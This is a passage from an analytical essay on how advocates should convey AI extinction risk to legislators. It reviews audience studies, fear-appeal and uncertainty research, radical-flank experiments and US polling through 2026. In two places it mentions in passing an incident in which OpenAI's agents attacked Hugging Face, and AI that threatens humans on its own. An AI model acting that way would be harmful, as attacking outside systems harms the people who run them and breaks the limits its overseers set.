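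The closest thing to a public test of MIRI's approach was an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. One was that language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

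About 180 people attended. Kestin and Soares asked them the same questions anonymously before and after, and could match the before and after answers of 89 people. They had adapted the main question, about extinction, from the AI Impacts survey, but told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

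The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 89, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 chose the same range again. The people who had known least about the subject moved most:

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
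| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about them. The share who felt very or completely confident in their answer also rose, from 17% to 28%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, since 93% already agreed, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

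Moderates predict that people will stop listening when they hear the blunt version. Few people in this audience seem to have stopped listening, but the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its members' average estimate before anyone spoke was already about ten points higher than our adviser's. A legislator who takes a meeting because it is on his calendar would be a much harder test of the blunt version.

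There was no control group, so nobody knows how far estimates would have risen after a milder talk, or after an hour of discussion with no talk. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they weren't impressed, the results would make the event look more persuasive than it was.

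Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way. This is evidence that the split of 29 up and 6 down wasn't luck, but it can't show whether people moved because the argument was good or because they were being polite. Kestin and Soares also had an interest in the outcome, since they ran the discussion themselves, and Soares leads MIRI and co-wrote the book. They acknowledge most of these limits.

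Before the event, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates, but afterwards the less familiar tended to give higher ones. This could be because newcomers had the most to learn from a good argument, or because they were the least able to spot a bad one. The authors suggest that experts may have been better placed to weigh Kestin's counterarguments. That may be so, but only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, which is too few to support much of a theory.

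Field tested whether readings could change experts' minds. His 111 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. One passage, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, was a calm explanation of the worry about misaligned goals. Another, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, was a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The others were from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* and, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that did not discuss existential risk.

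Concern rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" in their assigned reading. Field thinks the results show that experts have settled worldviews and may get defensive. Another explanation is that only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship funded the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in it.

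Field had suggested that experts worry less because they don't know the safety literature, and that better communication could help. His test gives little support to the second idea, at least for passages that take under five minutes to read. The passages also differed in author, tone and argument, so even if one had clearly worked best, it would have been hard to tell why.

### Fear, hope and support for regulation

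An experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fearful, hopeful and mixed warnings about existential risk from AI with a control condition. The fearful appeal raised people's estimates of the danger most. All three appeals increased support for regulation, but the hopeful one increased it most, partly because it persuaded people that regulation could work. Health researchers have found something similar about frightening warnings. The fearful appeal, however, had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Both fear and hope made people more likely to look for information and talk about the subject, a first step towards mobilization.

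So the best tone may depend on what the speaker wants. If our adviser only wants the reporting bill, she might do well to sound hopeful about it. If she wants a halt, she may have to frighten the legislator, though the six-month pause in the experiment is far milder than what MIRI wants. Neither tone requires her to misstate the risk. She can say "40%" and still sound hopeful as she explains why she thinks an international agreement could lower it. A person who sees a way out is being candid when she says so, even though people sometimes treat hope as the moderate option and fear as the candid one.

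Policy support also seems to depend less on fear of extinction than either side might expect. In Engagious's first round, participants favored six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe: Department of Energy testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of dangerous incidents, an emergency "kill switch", stricter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centers. Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals also liked the measures, but some doubted that companies would comply or that the government could enforce them.

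This helps moderates who propose modest bills, because voters can support such bills without believing that AI threatens extinction. It is less useful to people who think only a worldwide halt would help, because none of the six proposals comes close to one. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unrestrained, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Their worry about China led them to part of MIRI's position, though MIRI hardly needs to mention that worry.

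Engagious recommends that the speaker begin with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, move on to the Hugging Face incident, then to catastrophic risks, including AI that threatens humans on its own, and end with specific regulations. This order is neither clearly moderate nor clearly blunt. Our adviser could follow it and still be fully candid if she gives her 40% figure within the twenty minutes and makes clear which problem worries her most. She would be shading if she planned to stop after jobs. Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side, and participants doubted many of its claims about miraculous gains in health, food and the economy. Testing the other side's script is useful because real campaigns have opponents, and most message tests leave them out.

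In Britain, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, researched in partnership with the Minderoo Foundation, combined a survey of more than 2,700 adults with focus groups and real-time tests of five policy messages. The best messages named someone responsible, a consequence and a remedy. This finding is mainly advice about being specific, since a call for a halt and a call for annual reports can both have all of those features.

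The evidence on how much the messenger matters is mixed. Abel Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, tested messages about AI's effect on the environment. Negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. Engagious found that famous executives impressed liberals but not conservatives. Neither study is much evidence of whether Hinton and Bengio were as pivotal as MIRI thinks, because a Turing Award winner who warns about his own field is a different kind of messenger from an unfamiliar scientist or a chief executive with something to sell.

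### Testing a topic and testing candor

Comparing a message about extinction with one about jobs shows researchers which topic an audience prefers, but not whether someone who believes there is a 40% chance of extinction should say "40%". Suppose two advisers read *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and decide to talk about unemployment. One has always feared unemployment most, so she can take the advice without hiding anything. The other, our adviser, fears extinction more, so she would be putting a lesser worry first. The survey results would be the same for both, because respondents judged sentences that weren't attributed to a speaker.

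Most of the harms that MIRI and Soares attribute to moderation arise because listeners sense that the speaker is holding back, or later learn that she was. Online surveys can't measure these harms when respondents see only an anonymous sentence for a few seconds. They also can't measure the harms that moderates attribute to candor, such as an adviser no longer being invited to meetings.

To test candor, a study has to hold the speaker's belief fixed and vary how much of it she reveals. None of the studies described here does that. They mostly vary the harm, as Trippenbach and colleagues, Social Change Lab, and Hoes and Gilardi do, or the tone, as in the experiment with hopeful and fearful appeals. None told some people that an event had a 5% chance of happening and others that the same event had a 40% chance. Diffusion's five policy messages come closest to varying the request, but they also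 differed in other ways. The appeals experiment measured support for a pause afterwards, but it didn't test how people react to a speaker who demands one.

People mobilized by warnings about AI may demand only narrow rules. Social Change Lab asked its participants to sign a petition for AI regulation, which is a broadly relevant demand. But a parent who joins a campaign over chatbots and suicide may want age limits for chatbots, and may stop campaigning once she gets them. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could stall at parental controls, but they hope campaigners can turn anger about present harms into rules with wider uses, such as safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy became a single environmental agenda, though they call the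 comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction.

That is a reasonable gamble for a moderate who thinks audits would remove most of the risk, but a poor one for our adviser unless people who get involved out of concern for children go on to worry about superintelligence. No message test has followed its participants long enough to find out whether they do. The PauseAI organizer who approached 80,000 artists couldn't get them involved in the first place.

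Another limitation is that the studies questioned members of the public, people at a book talk, and AI experts rather than legislators. Our adviser's legislator may care more about what his party leadership thinks than about his own reaction to the word "extinction". Blunt candor could work well in a private briefing even if it leaves the public unmoved. It could also work on the public but fail with legislators, if they fear looking foolish more than their voters do.

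### An experiment that would help more

Researchers could recruit advisers who actually put the risk of extinction at about 40% and record each of them giving several versions of a short, calm briefing. In one, the adviser says there is a 40% chance that AI causes human extinction. In another, she mentions extinction but gives no number. In a third, she talks about an engineered virus and never mentions extinction. Each adviser records every version twice, once ending with a request for an international halt and once with a request for annual safety reports, which makes six briefings. Each participant watches one, chosen at random.

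Comparing the two extinction versions would show the effect of the number, and comparing the extinction version without a number to the virus version would show the effect of the harm described. Comparing the request for a halt with the request for reports would show the effect of what is requested. Nobody would have to say anything false, but advisers who give the virus briefing would not be fully candid, and the researchers should tell participants so at the end.

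Afterwards, the researchers would measure belief, policy support and mobilization separately. They would ask participants to estimate the risk, then ask whether they supported the halt and whether they supported the reports. Finally, they would invite participants to sign a real petition or write to a representative. They should also ask, "What do you think this person really believes the risk is?" If people who saw the virus briefing guess 5%, the adviser has misled them without their noticing. If they guess 30%, MIRI is right that audiences can tell.

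If 25% of people signed after one version and 30% after another, the trial would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 3,750 in total to compare the three descriptions of the danger. Testing whether stating 40% makes a demand for a halt more acceptable would take roughly four times as many people, because researchers would be comparing one difference with another. Some online experiments collect more responses than that.

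A month later, the researchers should tell every participant that the adviser puts the risk at 40%, and ask how much they trust her and whether they would listen to her again. This would test Soares's claim that moderates lose credibility when they finally say more, and the moderates' claim that they have been building credibility to use later. The moderates have a strong case if people who saw the milder briefing then trust her more than people who heard "40%" at the start, while MIRI has a strong case if those who saw the milder briefing feel tricked.

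Researchers could run a smaller version with live briefings for legislators' offices and count how many agree to a second meeting. With 400 offices split between two versions of the briefing, they could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more, if a quarter of offices normally say yes. Even a much bigger trial would measure only the effect of one adviser changing her message while the others keep theirs. If hundreds of advisers changed at once, legislators would also interpret "40%" or "some risk" differently.

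## Evidence from climate, health and protest movements

Nobody seems to have run those experiments on AI advisers. But advocates for other causes have long argued about whether to frighten an audience, admit doubt, or demand more than it will accept, and researchers have tested some of their claims.

### Radical flanks

A moderate who wants a reporting bill might welcome MIRI's presence, because annual reporting seems modest compared with a worldwide halt. Or she might fear that legislators will lump her together with MIRI and dismiss them both. Either result would be a radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing.

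The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect". He studied donations to the seven major American civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970, and a 2022 article in Waging Nonviolence cites his results as evidence that radicals helped the moderates. But historical records can't easily show what caused what. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that radicals may turn to extreme methods because a moderate group is already winning the public over.

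Two online experiments tested the effects of a group's demands separately from those of its behavior. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an invented animal rights group. Depending on the version, the group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals, and it either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and poured animals' blood over meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which was peaceful and had modest aims.

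The second experiment did the same with 1,656 people and the climate movement. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Its members either marched and taught, or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The second group lobbied and demonstrated peacefully, and its average support out of 100 depended on which version of the first group people had read about:

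| First group's methods | First group had a moderate demand | First group had a radical demand |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Destructive | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Destructive methods raised both support for the peaceful group and people's willingness to act for it by about four points on average. The radical demand had no detectable effect on either. In the animal rights experiment, methods also affected support for the peaceful group and demands didn't, although the radical demand made people identify with that group slightly more. Simpson and colleagues think the stone-throwers made the peaceful group look reasonable by contrast, so people identified with it more. They suspect that demands have less effect because the public trusts what activists do more than what they say about themselves.

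MIRI's demand is about as radical as possible, but the group pursues it with books and briefings, so it belongs in the top right of the table. Support there was 1.8 points higher than in the top left, with a margin of error of nearly four points either way if the four groups of participants were about equal in size. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that MIRI makes moderates look better, though it can't rule out a benefit as large as the one from throwing stones. It also gives little support to Alexander's fear that MIRI damages the rest of the movement, at least by asking for too much.

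A radical demand hurt the group that made it. On a seven-point scale, support for an animal rights group fell from 4.5 to 2.5 when it demanded an end to all use of animals, and from 3.9 to 3.0 when it used blockades and blood. The demand reduced support about twice as much as the tactics did. So a group in MIRI's position may lose support by being radical without helping its moderate allies.

This evidence has several limits. Participants rated organizations, whereas legislators mostly have to choose between policies. Simpson and colleagues didn't ask them whether a 15-year phase-out sounds more sensible just after hearing a proposal for a one-year phase-out, which is closer to what people mean by moving the Overton window. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines writes that audiences judge how radical a group is by its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. Simpson and colleagues varied objectives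 and tactics but not rhetoric, so they didn't test the effect of statements like "everyone dies."

Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast more likely. Simpson and colleagues warn that the effect could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are the same. Opponents could do this fairly easily in AI policy by calling anyone who mentions extinction a doomer. Simpson and colleagues also suggest that moderates may benefit more if they distance themselves from the radicals. If so, Bensinger's public quarrels with moderates may help the moderates slightly.

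The best-known evidence from a real protest is about Just Stop Oil, a British group that disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support and identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose by only two or three percentage points over about two weeks.

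The survey had no comparable group of people who hadn't heard about the motorway protest, so it can't be used to determine what would have happened without it. The annual United Nations climate conference also opened in Egypt that week. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change, and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth because of the conference. Several of the researchers worked for Social Change Lab, which also ran the British trial of AI messages, and Brent Simpson worked on both this study and the experiments.

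Later work has made the benefit to moderates look less dependable. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. A more moderate group did not benefit. Because its sample is representative and by far the largest, this experiment should count for at least as much as the two American ones.

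Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people in Britain invented newspaper articles about a protest over a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and 455 people in the United States invented articles about a protest over fracking. A radical wing raised support for the moderates in Britain, but only lowered support for the radicals in the United States. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Blockades and spray paint could turn people against the activists, but there was no sign that they turned people against the cause. However, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports six earlier experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause.

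Most of this dispute is about blockades and broken property, so it applies to AI campaigners who might try those tactics and hardly at all to MIRI. The exception is Simpson and colleagues' comparison of demands, but I wouldn't put much weight on either side of it until somebody repeats it with two AI policies as the demands and a legislator's staff as the participants.

### Fear appeals

A health department that shows smokers a diseased lung is making a fear appeal, a message that describes a danger to get people to follow its advice. Many practitioners believe such messages backfire. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Appealing to Fear* by pooling 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behavior.

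The frightening messages had a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. A typical person who saw one ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. But in the 21 samples that compared a very frightening message with a moderately frightening one, the two worked about equally well.

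This evidence counts against the moderate's view that mentioning extinction will make the legislator panic and stop listening. It also doesn't support the campaigner's view that the scariest version always works best. Our adviser says 40% because she believes it, not to produce a particular level of fear, and she can say it calmly.

The 2015 analysis also bears on mortality avoidance, one of the reasons Trippenbach and colleagues gave for why extinction messages did poorly. Messages used the word "death" in 89 of the 248 samples. Terror management theory predicts that such messages will do worse at first, while people are still pushing the thought away, and better after a delay. Among studies that measured the result on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, against 0.34 for the others. Among those that measured it more than two weeks later, the figures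 were 0.35 and 0.46. Tannenbaum and colleagues count the prediction as unsupported because the ranges of error overlap, but the same-day ranges overlap only slightly. The online tests of AI messages mostly measured immediate reactions, so they may have tested extinction messages when they were least effective.

Fear appeals had about twice the average effect when they included an efficacy statement (0.43 versus 0.21), which can assure people that the recommended action works or that they are capable of taking it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tried to separate the effects of these two assurances, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Telling people that the action works raised the effect from 0.18 to 0.35, but telling them that they could take it made no detectable difference.

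The later analysis doesn't independently confirm the 2015 one, because Albarracín worked on both and just over half of the 2015 sample reappears in the later one. The result about people's own abilities is also less certain than it looks, because only one of the experiments that Bigsby and Albarracín found varied the two kinds of assurance separately.

Still, blunt speakers often don't say that their proposal would work. An adviser who spends nineteen minutes warning a legislator about the danger and one minute on the treaty has probably divided her time badly. He knows how to vote for a treaty, but he doesn't know how governments could tell whether a rival was secretly training a dangerous model, or whether an agreement would survive its first violation. If she can't explain this, he has some excuse for doing nothing. The hopeful appeal for AI regulation worked partly for the same reason.

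Moderates can also make fear appeals whose remedy doesn't seem to work. An adviser does this if she warns of extinction and recommends annual safety reports, which are a believable remedy for careless companies but a poor one for extinction. This gives some support to Soares's complaint that large fears and small requests don't fit together. But it doesn't show that she should request more, since she could instead explain what the reports would make possible later.

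How far these findings apply to AI is doubtful. About 80% of the comparisons in the later analysis concerned health, and most of the advice in them protects the person who follows it. Unlike quitting smoking, signing a petition about superintelligence barely changes a person's own chance of survival. The 11 comparisons about the environment or society had an average effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for those about cancer. At 0.06, the typical person who saw the message is ahead of about 52% of the comparison group, barely more than the 50% expected if the message had no effect. However, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no significant differences between topics.

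Fear appeals had a larger effect when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than when they recommended a repeated activity, such as exercise (0.21). Signing a petition or voting is closer to getting vaccinated, but building a movement is closer to exercise because the same people need to turn up every month.

Climate researchers have run a much larger test on a subject nearer to AI. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 methods, proposed by experts, of encouraging people in 63 countries to act on climate change. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, reports 59,508 eligible participants, recruited between July 2022 and July 2023 by a team of 258 researchers. One of the methods was a gloomy text about the consequences of warming, meant to stir up negative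 emotions.

The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and how many pages of tedious number-checking participants would complete when each page paid for a real tree. Of the 11 interventions, the gloomy text increased information sharing the most, by about 12%. Making the problem feel closer strengthened beliefs the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. People who had read the gloomy text planted fewer trees than people who hadn't.

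None of the 11 methods increased tree planting, and several reduced it. Some participants may have run out of patience after the reading or writing, so we can't conclude that gloom makes people less willing to act. But people may share a message about extinction widely without doing more, such as writing to a legislator, so shares alone may be a poor measure of its effect.

In the climate test, the winning message changed with the measure. This is also a problem for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and similar tests, which rank messages on one measure and recommend the winner. Most of the benefit in the climate test came from people who weren't skeptical about climate change to begin with, whereas AI briefings are often meant to reach people who are skeptical of the risk.

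### Admitting uncertainty

An adviser's estimate of 40% is approximate. She might give it as "somewhere between 20 and 60", but she may worry that the legislator will take this to mean she has no idea.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested that worry in four experiments and a field experiment on the *BBC News* website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read short news-style texts, some of them about contested subjects such as immigration and climate change. Some texts gave a bare figure, some added a numerical range, and some said in words that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty. A range lowered their trust in the figure and in its source only slightly, and most of the loss of trust came from the verbal version. People's prior opinions about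 the subject did not change how they responded.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same for COVID-19 statistics in a later experiment with 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in its source.

Older research is more mixed. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic of how people react when a government gives a range for an environmental health risk. In the first, most people took the range as a sign of honesty. In the follow-up, people were evenly split on whether it was, about a third thought it made the government look less competent, and around 40% didn't think the government was telling the truth. A later reanalysis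 found that between 25% and 49% of participants saw a range as honest and competent, while between 8% and 20% saw it as dishonest and incompetent. An adviser who gives a range will lose some listeners but will probably gain more.

These results favor "20 to 60%" over "nobody can really say", but they don't show how people react to a range as wide as the adviser's. A statistician's range for unemployment is based on counting, and other statisticians would get nearly the same answer. The adviser's range describes her own doubt, and another expert's might not overlap with it at all. The experiments are better evidence against one excuse for vagueness, that admitting doubt about a number ruins trust in the person who gives it.

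### Reassurance and reversal in the pandemic

On February 29, 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were not effective in keeping the general public from catching the coronavirus, and that health workers might run short of them. Five weeks later the government recommended that everybody wear a cloth face covering in public. Adams may have believed both claims. But many people concluded that officials had played down the benefits of masks to save them for hospitals, and the episode became a standard example of why one shouldn't trust health advice.

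It is hard to measure how much damage this did, because Americans' trust in health officials was also dividing along party lines for other reasons. Experiments can isolate the effect better. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans about COVID-19 projections. Playing down a projection's uncertainty could raise support for policies based on it in the short term. When participants learned that projections had later been reversed, the gain could shrink, and trust in science could fall. Stressing uncertainty can also reduce trust in some settings.

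Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) studied a choice closer to the one our adviser faces. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, they gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes descriptions of a vaccine that were either open about its drawbacks or vague and reassuring. Openness made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

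This evidence supports the moderates' claim that stating an unwelcome fact can reduce support for what a speaker is asking for now. It also supports MIRI's claims that candor can earn trust even when it reduces support, and that people sometimes notice when a speaker is being vague. They noticed even though no one later revealed the missing facts. The models of reputation don't require audiences to be that perceptive.

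The vaccine case differs from our adviser's in at least two ways. First, people about to have an injection have a strong reason to look for what a description leaves out, while a legislator hearing about "tail risks" between two meetings may not. Second, the candid health official admitted something that made her own recommendation less attractive, so listeners could tell that she wasn't just selling it. An adviser who wants AI regulated helps her own case when she says "40%". She would make an equivalent admission by saying that most researchers who answer surveys give a lower figure, or that she doesn't know whether a treaty would hold. If the vaccine result carries over, admissions like these would lead listeners to trust her.

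### Scientists who understate

James Hansen, the NASA scientist who told Congress in 1988 that global warming had begun, thought climate scientists said too little, whereas Schneider's worry about "scary scenarios" assumed they were tempted to say too much. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), Hansen described a lawyer asking him to name a glaciologist who agreed that seas would probably rise by more than a meter this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't name one on the spot, though he wrote that ice sheet experts had seemed to him deeply concerned in conversations and emails.

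He blamed this on the habits of science. Researchers earn respect for caution and caveats, and they don't lose grants for waiting for more data. He thought these habits could delay warnings about a danger that builds slowly and can't be reversed until it was too late. Much of his evidence was his own impression of colleagues, and MIRI relies on the same kind of evidence when it says that people elsewhere privately agree with it.

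In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections, particularly those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with what then happened. In one of the clearer cases, sea level rose by about 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006, while the panel's best estimate had been less than 2. They also examined how scientists had handled possible ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Some projections had been too high, but more had been too low. They concluded that climate scientists lean towards the less alarming answer, and suggested that they do so because they value restraint, objectivity and moderation.

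The weakness of this argument is that a forecast can be low for reasons other than timidity. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, and said the figures excluded rapid changes in ice flow because nobody could model them well. That omission could reflect caution or simply a lack of knowledge. Brysse and colleagues also relied on a handful of cases, and other cases point the opposite way. The same assessment included a claim that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the panel later withdrew.

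Hansen's numbers haven't proved clearly more accurate either. To illustrate how fast sea level might rise, he supposed that melting ice sheets would add a centimeter in the decade from 2005 and that the amount would then double every ten years, for a total of about five meters by 2095. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimeters by 2100 under very high emissions, and said it couldn't rule out about two meters. These figures are well above the IPCC's 2007 projections but far below five meters.

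The panel disclosed the 2007 report's omission, so nobody lied, but a busy official would have remembered "59 centimeters" as the worst case and forgotten the sentence about ice. In a close parallel from AI policy, a legislator who reads "we looked only at risks from current models" in a briefing can come away thinking that those are all the risks there are.

Hansen and Brysse describe two different problems, and anonymous surveys of AI researchers would correct for only one of them. If experts are merely reticent in public, the anonymous median of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey reflects what they believe, and only their testimony and statements to the press understate their concern. But if restraint has shaped their beliefs, because a dramatic conclusion feels unscientific to them even in private, the 10% would itself be too low.

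Nobody can check estimates of extinction risk against what happened, the way Brysse and colleagues checked predictions of sea level rise. If AI systems have mostly gained abilities earlier than AI researchers predicted, that would suggest some of the same caution, though a researcher who misjudges how soon AI will write good software can still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

AI researchers also work under different pressures from glaciologists. Many own shares in companies that profit if people believe AI will soon be powerful, and lose money if people believe it should be banned. That could raise their estimates of its abilities and lower their estimates of its dangers, or raise both if Kayser-Bril is right that frightening talk benefits the industry. Our adviser therefore shouldn't adjust the survey figure upwards for the legislator because of what happened with sea levels.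 She can tell him that experts on another slow-moving danger were sometimes too cautious, and let him decide how much weight to give that.

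## Polls and the timing of shifts in acceptable opinion

Warnings about human extinction from AI were rare in politics before 2023 and common by the autumn of 2026. Advocates of candor think blunt speakers caused this change, while others credit improvements in AI or alarming behavior by AI systems. Each explanation predicts that opinion moved at a particular time, and pollsters were asking about AI throughout, so the dates of shifts in poll results offer a rough test. The test works only with questions that pollsters have repeated, because small differences in wording greatly change the answers.

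### How much depends on the wording

In September and October 2026, several pollsters asked Americans about the end of humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the highest figure, for people concerned about a threat to human survival. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, gives the lowest. The polls in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* fall in between.

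| What people said in autumn 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| They are concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About 67% |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (voters only) | 62% |
| There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

Opinion can't have swung by 40 points in a few weeks. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could well say she is concerned about it but probably wouldn't call it a high risk.

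Polls can get different results even when they ask about the same statement. In 2023, one poll found that 59% of American adults agreed with the CAIS statement on extinction, and another, in July, found that 70% of voters did. The difference could come from who took part or which answers they could choose, so the two figures don't show that agreement rose.

Differences like these probably explain two contradictory accounts of findings by the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. According to one, Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, say that concern has held steady at around 60%, citing a 2023 British government survey and Seismic's own survey in five countries in June 2025. Surveys of different populations can produce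 similar figures even if opinion has changed, so these two aren't good evidence that concern held steady. The evidence for the supposed fall is even weaker, because a single survey can't show a two-year change unless someone compares it with an earlier one.

A writer could easily produce such a fall by accident. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that 85% of Americans were concerned: 31% extremely, 27% very and 27% somewhat. Leaving out the "somewhat" group would give 58%, and counting only the most worried would give 31%. Neither the fall nor the steady 60% belongs in a series.

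### What the repeated questions show

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have come closest to asking a repeated question about extinction. In May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten humanity's future, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* adds that 22% disagreed and 17% weren't sure. In August 2025, 58% agreed and 20% disagreed, as GovTech reported. Ipsos interviewed 4,446 people for that poll, a month before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. By early October 2026, 62% of registered voters agreed, which Reuters describes as roughly the same as among voters in August 2025.

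The share of voters who thought AI could put humanity's future at risk hardly moved between the last two rounds, even though in that time the book came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, several insiders warned that AI could kill everyone, and AI systems became far more capable. The wording of the question changed slightly each time.

General attitudes have changed much more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports annual surveys with Bentley University on whether AI does more harm than good. Napolitan News Service (2025) has asked registered voters three times whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America.

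| Share who agree | 2023 | 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could put humanity's future at risk | 61% (May) | 58% (August) | 62% of voters (October 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% (2026) |
| AI programs are bad for America | 34% (June) | 28% (July) | 40% (December 2025) |

The lower two rows follow the same pattern. People were fairly hostile to AI in 2023, warmed to it over the next two years and then cooled again. AI improved throughout, so people didn't simply become more hostile as it got better.

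Because the question uses the word "could", the flat top row shows how many people accept that the danger is possible, but not how large they think it is. A voter who answered yes in 2025 because she thought AI had a 2% chance of ending humanity would answer yes again if she now thought the chance was 40%.

Two YouGov polls with similar questions suggest that some people may have become more worried. In April 2023, 44% of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to cause human extinction. In October 2025, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely to "destroy humanity", according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). An advocate of candor might credit the nine-point increase to the book, which came out a month before the second poll, but destroying humanity could mean something short of extinction, which would make the second question easier to agree with.

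### The letters of 2023

Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Pew's earlier polls show that almost all of the increase came between December 2022 (38%) and August 2023 (52%).

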